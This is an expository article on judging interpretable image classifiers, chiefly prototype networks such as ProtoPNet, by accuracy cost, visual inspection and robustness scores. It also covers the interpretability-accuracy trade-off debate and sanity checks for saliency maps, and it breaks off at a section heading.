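# Judging interpretable models by accuracy cost, visual inspection and robustness scores

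## Prototype networks and the three ways their explanations are judged

An interpretable model is one whose structure lets a person follow how it gets from an input to an output. A short decision tree is interpretable because anyone can trace its branches. An ordinary image classifier turns a photograph into a class label through millions of learned numbers, hardly any of which mean anything to a person. Part-prototype networks are meant to be both accurate and interpretable. Such a network scores how closely regions of a picture match a set of learned prototypes, then adds up the scores to choose a class. Each prototype should stand for one part of an object, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The explanation takes the form "this part of the photograph looks like that part of a training photograph".

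Researchers usually defend prototype networks on three grounds: the networks classify nearly as well as opaque ones, their prototypes look sensible to people, and their explanations change little when the image is slightly altered. How far these are reasons to trust an explanation depends on what the network computes and which parts of the explanation come directly from that computation.

### Why a built-in explanation needs evidence

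A post-hoc explanation identifies what mattered to the output of an opaque model after the model is finished. The familiar example is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the pixels. Built-in interpretability comes from the model's own structure. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that models for high-stakes decisions should have interpretability built in, because attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-authored, applied the idea to images. It introduced ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), the model for most part-prototype networks since, and stressed that the network's explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc".

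Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, express the distinction between post-hoc and built-in explanations as an equation. A post-hoc method has a model f and a separate explanation e, and the two can disagree. In a built-in model, e(x) = f(x), so the explanation is the computation. Prototype methods can be of either kind. *OPAL* (2026) introduces a new built-in network and also lists recent methods that extract prototypes from a frozen classifier.

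If the class score is by construction a sum of prototype scores, a list of those scores must describe the sum correctly, but researchers still have to show that the rest of the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their advice applies directly here: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Their example is attention, a mechanism that gives each word of a text a weight. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want built-in explanations to be tested in the same way as post-hoc ones.

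### How ProtoPNet classifies a picture

Most tests of these networks use CUB-200-2011, or CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 59 per species. Its annotations cover 15 body-part locations, 312 yes-or-no attributes and a bounding box around the bird. CUB suits these tests well because closely related species differ in small local details, the part locations let a program check where a prototype lands, and a person with no training in ornithology can tell a wing from a head. Caltech, which publishes the dataset, warns that its pictures overlap with ImageNet, the large general photo collection on which most image networks are first trained. Absolute accuracies on CUB may therefore be too high for all models, but the difference in accuracy between two models should be less affected if both started from the same ImageNet training.

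ProtoPNet's first component is the backbone, a standard convolutional network (layers of small filters that slide across the picture) with its usual final layer removed and two small layers added on top. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. The grid roughly keeps the photograph's layout, so the upper-left cell corresponds to the upper-left of the photograph.

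A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten of them, which makes 2,000 for CUB. For each prototype, the network takes the squared Euclidean distance d between the prototype and the vector in each of the 49 cells, and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a tiny positive constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. Without ε, the formula is log(1 + 1/d), which is large when the two vectors nearly coincide and close to zero when they are far apart. The 49 scores form the prototype's similarity map.

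The network keeps only the largest score in each map, so each prototype contributes one number, the score of its best match anywhere in the picture. In the paper's illustration, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow's head. Inverting the formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

For each class, a final layer multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns the class totals into probabilities. In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head has a similarity score of 6.499 and the wing 4.392 before weighting, and the woodpecker class has the highest total.

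### A small example

This example uses a grid of four cells and two species with one prototype each, a red crown for species A and a striped wing for species B. The distances below are invented, and ε is 0.0001.

| Cell | d to crown (A) | Similarity | d to wing (B) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 0.05 | 3.04 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| top right | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| bottom left | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
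| bottom right | 2.0 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 0.44 |

The crown's best match is 3.04, at the top left, and the wing's is 1.10, at the bottom left. ProtoPNet starts training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. Species A therefore scores 3.04 − 0.5 × 1.10 = 2.49 and species B scores 1.10 − 0.5 × 3.04 = −0.42, which softmax converts to probabilities of roughly 95% and 5%. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero. If they reach zero, the scores become 3.04 and 1.10, and species A's probability falls to about 87%.

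Two features of this arithmetic matter for reading real explanations. First, the maximum uses only one cell in four, so doubling the bottom-right distances would not change any output. Second, weak matches still add to a class's score. Species B gets 1.10 points from a wing that isn't especially close to anything in the picture. This is harmless once, but a class in the full network has ten prototypes, and ten such scores total 11, more than the 9.21 from a single perfect match with this ε. A class total can therefore depend on many weak matches, most of which would be missing from a display of the two or three strongest prototypes.

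### From a vector to a picture of a bird's head

The first stage of training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the final weights stay fixed. The training objective has three terms: a penalty for wrong classifications, a cluster cost that pulls at least one vector of each training picture towards some prototype of the picture's own class, and a separation cost that pushes the picture's vectors away from the prototypes of other classes. Chen and colleagues trained with class labels alone, on photographs cropped to the bird, and the objective has no term for body parts. Whether a prototype settles on a wing, a colour or a patch of branch therefore depends on what happens to lower the objective.

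At this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. Projection searches all training pictures of the prototype's class for the nearest vector and replaces the prototype with it. The prototype is then exactly the network's encoding of one location in one training picture, so the network's designers can show that picture as the prototype's meaning.

Moving 2,000 prototypes could change how the network classifies pictures. Chen and colleagues proved that if the prototypes move only a little, a picture that the network classified correctly by a wide enough margin keeps its class. With ten prototypes per class, the theorem's formula requires a lead of at least about 14 points over the runner-up, more than twice what the woodpecker's head was worth, so the guarantee does not cover close calls. After projection, the last stage of training refits only the final weights and shrinks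 the negative ones, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the kind "it is species A because it is not species B".

To show the user a result, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, so that each cell spreads over an area about 32 pixels wide. It keeps the pixels whose values reach the 95th percentile of the enlarged map and draws the smallest rectangle around them. The rectangle from the training photograph becomes the picture of the prototype, and the rectangle on a new photograph marks the region that supposedly looks like the prototype.

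The built-in guarantee does not extend to the rectangle drawn on the photograph, which is trustworthy only if the vector in a cell of the feature map describes the piece of the photograph under that cell. Each layer of the backbone mixes neighbouring positions, and Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* that nothing guarantees that the deep layers keep spatial information intact. Nauta and Seifert accept that the classification process is correct by design, but they make an exception for this step from vector to image patch.

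The other gap is that "looks like" refers to similarity between backbone outputs, which no one can read. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a pair of matching patches informs a person only if the person and the network find them similar for the same reasons. Otherwise, the person would have to interpret the raw vectors, which are the opaque part of the model. They also demonstrated the problem with noise, invisible to the eye, that moves a prototype's best match from a bird's head to its stomach.

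Later networks mostly keep this frame and change a piece or two of it:

- ProtoTree, from Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, puts one prototype at each fork of a decision tree, which leaves about 200 prototypes for CUB and about 8 decisions per picture.
- ProtoPool, from Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, lets classes share a pool of 202 prototypes, and scores each one by its highest similarity minus its average similarity, to discourage prototypes that match everywhere.
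- TesNet, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to one another, so that they overlap less, and replaces distance with projection onto the prototype.
- PIP-Net, from Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, has no separate prototype vectors: each channel of the backbone's output serves as a prototype, and training rewards the network for giving two altered views of the same patch the same one.

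The PIP-Net paper gives a toy example of why that last change might matter. Suppose one class contains every picture with a sun or a dog, and the other class contains the rest. An objective that only pulls pictures of a class towards shared prototypes could produce a single prototype for "sun or dog". That prototype would classify perfectly, but no person would think that a patch showing a sun and a patch showing a dog look alike.

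### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Papers on interpretability often conflate the two.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that answers questions about a text and explains each answer with a heat map over the words. The map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People will do better with the heat maps, because a sensible-looking map goes along with a correct answer. The explanation is therefore useful, and plausible whenever the system is right, but it is not faithful, because the highlighted words had no part in the decision. In some settings, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none.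 Their example is a judge who reads the explanation for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes it shows how the model reached that prediction.

In a prototype network, an explanation can look silly and still be faithful. Chen and colleagues noticed that some of ProtoPNet's prototypes correspond to background, and proposed to prune them automatically. But if the network uses the sky to tell a gull from a sparrow, a prototype that shows a patch of sky is faithful, and a user would want to see it.

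Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People could check the explanation only if they already understood how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need it. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to remain out of reach, and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

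### The three criteria

The field has no agreed way to test explanations. Nauta and Seifert sort the desirable qualities of an explanation into twelve properties, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) implements 22 metrics, 13 of them new. Arguments for prototype networks still tend to rely on accuracy, visual appearance and robustness.

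Accuracy cost is the difference in test accuracy between the interpretable model and a comparable opaque one, usually the same backbone with an ordinary final layer. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet loses at most 3.5 percentage points on CUB. A small accuracy cost is a reason to replace the opaque model only if the explanation is worth having. Predictive accuracy is not among Nauta and Seifert's twelve properties of a good explanation, and the "sun or dog" prototype shows why, since it explains poorly without lowering accuracy.

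In visual inspection, people look at the prototypes and highlighted regions and judge whether they make sense, either informally, from a few examples in a paper, or in a controlled study. If the patches from the new photograph and the training photograph both show a striped wing, people naturally infer that the network recognised the bird by its striped wing. The original case for ProtoPNet relied heavily on this kind of inspection. Chen and colleagues decided against a numerical measure of interpretability because the existing one needed finely labelled images that did not suit bird species. They argued instead that the network's reasoning resembles a person's. Huang and colleagues later complained that the whole line of work had demonstrated interpretability with only a few visual examples. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, looking at prototypes measures plausibility.

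A robustness score measures how little an explanation changes when someone perturbs the input, either with random noise or with an adversarial perturbation, a small change optimised to do as much damage as possible. The main example for prototype networks is Huang and colleagues' stability score. It uses CUB's part locations to check whether a prototype covers the same body parts before and after noise is added, and averages the share of test pictures on which it does. An explanation that moves from the head to the stomach is taken to reflect accidental details of the pixels rather than something real in the model. This inference relies on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state explicitly, that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They add that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. A single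 pair of near-identical pictures with the same prediction but different explanations is evidence against a method, while a proof would have to cover a vast number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

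## Whether built-in interpretability costs accuracy

Many machine-learning researchers assume that a model people can understand will predict less accurately than one they can't. If they are right, a hospital or court that wants an understandable model has to decide how many extra wrong predictions it will accept. Rudin and others think the loss of accuracy is usually close to zero. The two sides often have different kinds of data in mind, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

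### What the number depends on

If A(f) is the test accuracy of an interpretable model f, and A(g) that of an opaque model g, then

accuracy cost = A(g) − A(f)

A cost of 0.03 means that the interpretable model makes three more mistakes per hundred cases than the opaque one, and a negative cost means that it makes fewer. The formula does not specify which opaque model serves as g, which data both models use, or how much effort is spent tuning each one. Researchers also replace accuracy with other performance measures, which can change the result.

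Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), trained the same set of models on two public-policy problems. One was to predict, from 1,044 records, which Portuguese students would fail their final year of high school. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could choose which to inspect. Because the schools can tutor only a quarter of the students and the assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, Bell and colleagues also measured precision at 25%, the share of correct picks among the quarter of cases that a model ranks highest. Each opaque model below combines many decision trees.

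| Model | Type | Housing, accuracy | Housing, precision at 25% | Education, precision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | opaque | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | opaque | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Extra trees | opaque | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | interpretable | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Single decision tree | interpretable | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

On the housing data, the best opaque and best interpretable models differ by about one point of accuracy, but XGBoost beats the single decision tree by seven points on precision at 25%. If assessors inspected a quarter of the houses, that difference would mean about 380 more visits to the right houses. Someone who had picked the random forest as the opaque model would have reported no loss. On the education data, logistic regression ties with XGBoost and beats extra trees by 12 points. A useful figure for the accuracy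 cost therefore compares the best opaque model someone would realistically use with the best interpretable one, on the measure that matters for the decision.

Tuning can also reverse a ranking, as it did for two generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input variable, so a reader can see how predicted risk changes with, say, age. The study that introduced IGANN, a GAM built from neural networks, reported that it could outperform the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a GAM built from small decision trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that EBM was often stronger, and attributed the difference to the earlier study's settings, which had not allowed EBM to use any interactions between variables. Both models are interpretable, but an incompletely tuned opaque model would distort an accuracy cost in the same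 way.

### The argument that the trade-off is a myth

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. The idea became standard. A much-copied chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. Rudin pointed out that the chart's axes have no units and that no data lie behind it. In the 2018 paper that called for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, Rudin described it as a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. The argument goes roughly like this:

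1. When the data are a table of meaningful variables, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.
2. Someone who can read a model can find mistakes in the data and fix them. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves this benefit out.
3. Many datasets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a collection that large probably includes a readable one.
4. Therefore, nobody should assume that a high-stakes decision needs an opaque model without first making a serious attempt at an interpretable one.

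Rudin's evidence for the first two premises comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models then exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful variables. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complex methods never improved on logistic regression in this project.

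Credit scoring is another case. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in a published comment that all his models with between 27 and 36 variables performed the same on test data. His scorecard did slightly better than a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and one of them won a prize.

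A better-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, but Rudin shows that a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. However, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it, so matching its accuracy is little evidence of how accurate a truly complex model could be.

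The method behind the three rules makes the price of simplicity explicit. It searches for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. By choosing λ, modellers decide in advance how much training accuracy they are willing to give up for a shorter model.

### Why many good models make a simple one likely

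The third premise is the theoretical core of the argument. Breiman himself had noticed that a dataset often allows many different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data. If f* is the model with the lowest error, the Rashomon set is

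{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where θ is the amount of extra error that someone is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class, in other words the fraction of models that are good.

Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If 526 of the models are simple and are scattered through the class at random, the chance that none of them is good is about one in 200. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes 5,156 simple ones to reach the same odds, and if 5% are good, it takes 104. So a larger good set is more likely to include at least one simple model.

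Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, simple models are not a random sample of complex ones. Their main theorem replaces the assumption of random sampling with three conditions: the error changes only slightly when a model's outputs change slightly, every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and the Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models. Under these conditions, each separate neighbourhood contains at least one simple model that is also accurate.

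The argument depends heavily on the requirement that a simple model lies close to every good complex one. Approximation theory guarantees something like this for certain pairs of model classes, for instance when step functions approximate smooth curves. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets people use. As an indirect test, they suggest comparing several very different algorithms on the same dataset. If the algorithms reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large, and searching for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile.

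They also found the same pattern in all 52 datasets they took from a public repository. As they allowed deeper decision trees, or polynomials with more terms, the error at first fell while the Rashomon ratio held steady or grew. Past a certain point, the error stopped falling and the ratio shrank, because the extra complexity was adding mostly bad models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports the same fall in the ratio on 19 datasets.

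Rudin now emphasises noise, the cause named in that paper's title. A problem is noisy if identical inputs can have different outcomes, as when two people with the same age and criminal record leave prison and only one is arrested again. Noise makes complex models generalise badly, which leads the modeller to choose a simpler class, where a larger fraction of the models is good. Complex models can't be more accurate, because the remaining error comes from the noise.

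Rudin states that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise, which limits this argument. The standard example is computer vision, where a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and where very complex neural networks dominate. Identifying a bird species from a photograph is much closer to finding a chair in a picture than to predicting an arrest, so the best theoretical reason to expect an interpretable model without a loss of accuracy doesn't cover the task on which researchers test most prototype networks. For images, the 2018 paper relied instead on the example of prototype networks, which it described as approximately as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

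### Objections and middle positions

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) defend a modest version of the trade-off. They ask whether, for *some* real-world tasks, better performance necessarily means less explainability. This version could be true even if many tabular datasets show no accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models. A gap on a few image datasets also wouldn't show that the trade-off holds everywhere.

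Crook and colleagues doubt that Rashomon sets are typically large and that large ones must contain simple models. A theorem by Semenova and colleagues partly addresses the second doubt by giving conditions under which a large set does contain simple models, but someone still has to check that a given dataset meets them. Crook and colleagues add that decision trees become unreadable when they grow too large. A tree that needs thousands of branches to match a neural network isn't interpretable in practice, even though decision trees are classed as interpretable models.

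Even if a good simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rudin answers that current software finds accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. The benchmark by Billa and colleagues supports both points. Software that searches for optimal small trees produced much smaller trees than ordinary methods, with slightly lower predictive performance, but took about a hundred times as long.

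The most important objection for images concerns what Crook and colleagues call hidden patterns, combinations of inputs that help prediction but are too intricate to write down. Rudin had argued that if a black box can use a pattern, an interpretable model might find it too. Crook and colleagues reply that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language, and that deep networks that learned their own features then did far better. People can easily recognise a wing but can't define one in terms of pixels.

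Prototype networks don't refute this objection, because they keep a deep network, with its unreadable vectors, as their backbone. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, call such models hybrids and observe that they change what "interpretable" means. Rudin's simple models for tabular data fit on an index card, whereas a ProtoPNet for CUB has 2,000 prototypes on top of a full-sized convolutional network. It is much less surprising that such a network comes close to the accuracy of its own backbone than that three rules do as well as a black box.

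Crook and colleagues propose considering development time alongside performance and explainability. With a fixed amount of time, a team may have to choose between performance and explainability, while more time can improve both. They also ask for equal effort on interpretable and opaque models. If an interpretable model gets months of expert work, the opaque model should get the same amount for a fair comparison, including time to study its internals with post-hoc methods.

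Bell and colleagues questioned the other half of the trade-off, whether people understand interpretable models any better. They recruited 168 education workers and 168 real estate workers and gave each person one opaque and one interpretable model. Participants had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and name the model's most important variable. On average, they did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the variable at the top, whether or not it mattered most. Bell and colleagues admit that the second task was confusing, because participants saw one student or house but had to answer about the model as a whole. Grote and Buchholz add that people who see a model for the first time may struggle with details that would help them after months of use. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that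 a model is worth a loss of accuracy just because it belongs to an interpretable class.

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability often disappears once the purpose of the model is clear. They define a trade-off as genuine only if the two goals can't both be met and the choice between them is hard. Recidivism prediction fails the first condition, because a simple model is already both accurate and interpretable. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, fails the second. Its predictions are hypotheses that scientists check by experiment, so accuracy clearly matters more for now. They also point out that nobody has proved that the trade-off exists, whereas there is a mathematical proof that certain definitions of fairness conflict.

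Their argument is about how to choose between models, and it doesn't show that the accuracy cost is any smaller. An interpretable replacement for AlphaFold might be far less accurate, and they conclude only that choosing between the two would be easy. They find the choice harder for medical images, because doctors need correct diagnoses and also need to know when to distrust the model. For these images they turn to prototype networks, and cite one for breast lesions in mammograms that is nearly as accurate as the state of the art.

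### What large comparisons on tabular data found

The claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, where large benchmarks can test it directly. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven generalized additive models (GAMs) with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings for every model and used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, for a total of 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

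This is good evidence against the view that only black boxes can be highly accurate. It's better evidence than a collection of success stories, because the tuning was systematic and the datasets weren't all ones on which a simple model had already done best. But it only counts against a strict trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. An opaque model can still do better on a particular dataset, as XGBoost did on the King County houses when Bell and colleagues measured precision at 25%.

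The benchmark by Billa and colleagues is much larger, covering 216 real-world datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. It tests nine methods on the 137 regression problems (predicting a number) and seven on the 79 classification problems (choosing between two classes). Billa and colleagues count all of these methods as interpretable, so the benchmark has no opaque model to compare them with and can't measure the accuracy cost of interpretability.

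It does show how much the choice of interpretable model matters. In regression, EBM ranked first, followed by IGANN, polynomial regression and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Plain linear models and single decision trees were in the bottom group. Measuring the accuracy lost to interpretability with a linear model would therefore often give a larger figure than measuring it with EBM. Rudin makes the same criticism of Breiman, whose simple models were linear regressions and trees from a 1984 algorithm that doesn't search for the best tree. In classification, the differences were much smaller. EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other models' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking.

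Even among interpretable models, the more accurate one can be harder to read. In this benchmark, polynomial regression was more accurate than plain linear regression, but it used many more terms, including products and powers of variables that are hard to interpret.

### The gap for prototype networks

For bird photographs, the comparison is unusually clean, because a prototype network and an opaque one can share a backbone. Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB with six backbones from three standard families, and trained each backbone with an ordinary final layer on the same cropped photographs. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the cost in percentage points:

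| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | −1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | −2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 2.1 |

With ResNet-34, ProtoPNet is 3.1 points less accurate than the plain network. On CUB's 5,794 test photographs, that is about 180 more mistakes, or 18% more than the plain network makes. With the two VGG backbones, which are older and weaker, ProtoPNet is more accurate than the plain network. Prototypes raise accuracy by almost three points with VGG-19 and lower it by 3.5 with ResNet-152, so a paper that reported only one of these backbones could support either conclusion. Someone choosing a bird classifier would care more about the best network of each type. The best plain network, ResNet-34, is 2.1 points more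 accurate than the best ProtoPNet, which uses DenseNet-121.

Later variants, including TesNet, closed the gap with the same ResNet-34 backbone. Comparisons between papers need more care, because papers often change other things along with the prototypes. For example, ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs that includes many birds, so some of its accuracy on CUB may come from the pretraining. Even so, the remaining loss of accuracy on CUB is small enough that accuracy alone is no longer a good reason to reject prototype networks for that dataset.

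### What equal accuracy leaves open

Accuracy cost can show whether an interpretable model is accurate enough to use in place of a black box, and Rudin proposed two policies that use it this way. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduced a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. How much accuracy an explanation is worth is a separate question, which depends on the people who use it and how badly a mistake would affect them.

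Neither policy would test whether the explanation is any good. Showing that a network is as accurate as the opaque one would show that its explanations are right only with a further premise, for example that models which predict equally well must use the same evidence. The Rashomon effect is a reason to reject that premise. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes it as many models meeting the same standard of accuracy but processing the information in the data in substantially different ways. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that if many models fit the data well, it's unclear which one to interpret.

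So when there are many good models, a readable one is likely to exist, but accuracy can't identify which model's explanation is correct. Two prototype networks could both score 79.2% on CUB, with the same accuracy cost of 3.1 points, even if one network's prototypes respond to heads and wings and the other's respond partly to the branches and water behind the birds.

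## What people can judge by looking at prototypes

If two prototype networks are equally accurate but one of them partly relies on branches and water, the natural way to find out is to look at their prototypes. Researchers have done this since ProtoPNet, but visual inspection can mean any of three things:

- Hand-picked examples: researchers print a few explanations in a paper, and readers decide whether they make sense.
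- Ratings: participants score explanations or choose the one they prefer. No answer is wrong.
- Tasks with a right answer: participants use an explanation to work out something the researchers can check, such as which class the model chose.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, object, like Huang and colleagues, that researchers often argue for interpretability with a few examples. Such examples prove only that good explanations exist. If a third of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes made no sense, its designers could still fill every figure with the rest. Having people rate randomly chosen explanations avoids this problem but measures only plausibility. If participants instead do a task with a right answer, researchers can tell from their scores when they were convinced but wrong. A high score proves less on some tasks than on others, because people can solve some of them without looking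 at the pictures.

### Why ask people at all

The best argument for human judgement is that explanations are for people. A printout of a network's weights describes its computation perfectly but doesn't help anyone understand it. Kim and colleagues argue that automatic scores can't replace human studies, because the scores don't measure how useful people find an explanation when making a decision.

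Prototype networks also call for human inspection because the explanation "this looks like that" is partly a claim about how two image patches look, and only people can judge whether it is true.

This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg, who would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People can say whether two patches look alike, and researchers can measure whether an explanation helps people with a task. But nobody can tell from a patch alone whether the network used what the patch shows.

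### Pictures that look right and ignore the model

The best-known evidence for this limit comes from saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in a picture. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, even though it uses no classifier or training data. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

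They proposed two tests that don't depend on anyone's eye. One randomises the model's parameters:

1. Compute the saliency map of a picture for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the network's top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer to the bottom, until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

If the map hardly changes as the network's weights are randomised, it can't be explaining what the network learned. The other test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

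Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score, and GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

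Methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value gave intermediate results. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of the network, although the signs of the values were already scrambled. The bird stayed visible because of the multiplication. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for example, the background pixels have the value zero, so their importance is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is random.

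Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later objected, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the test's results depend on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained and an untrained network might both respond to the digit, and two similar maps might both be right. They therefore designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different parts of the picture. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output does not depend on it, but they worry that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

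Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. Pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. And when the randomisation starts at the top, the lower layers stay intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. A map that changes completely may therefore be worse than one that changes partly. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured how far the class score fell, Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient. They recommend the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check for whether a map responds to the model at all. Researchers still use it on new interpretable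 models, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

These criticisms weaken the case against particular methods, but they don't show that visual inspection is reliable, because an edge detector still produces a convincing "explanation" of a network without using the network.

### Pictures that look wrong although the model is fine

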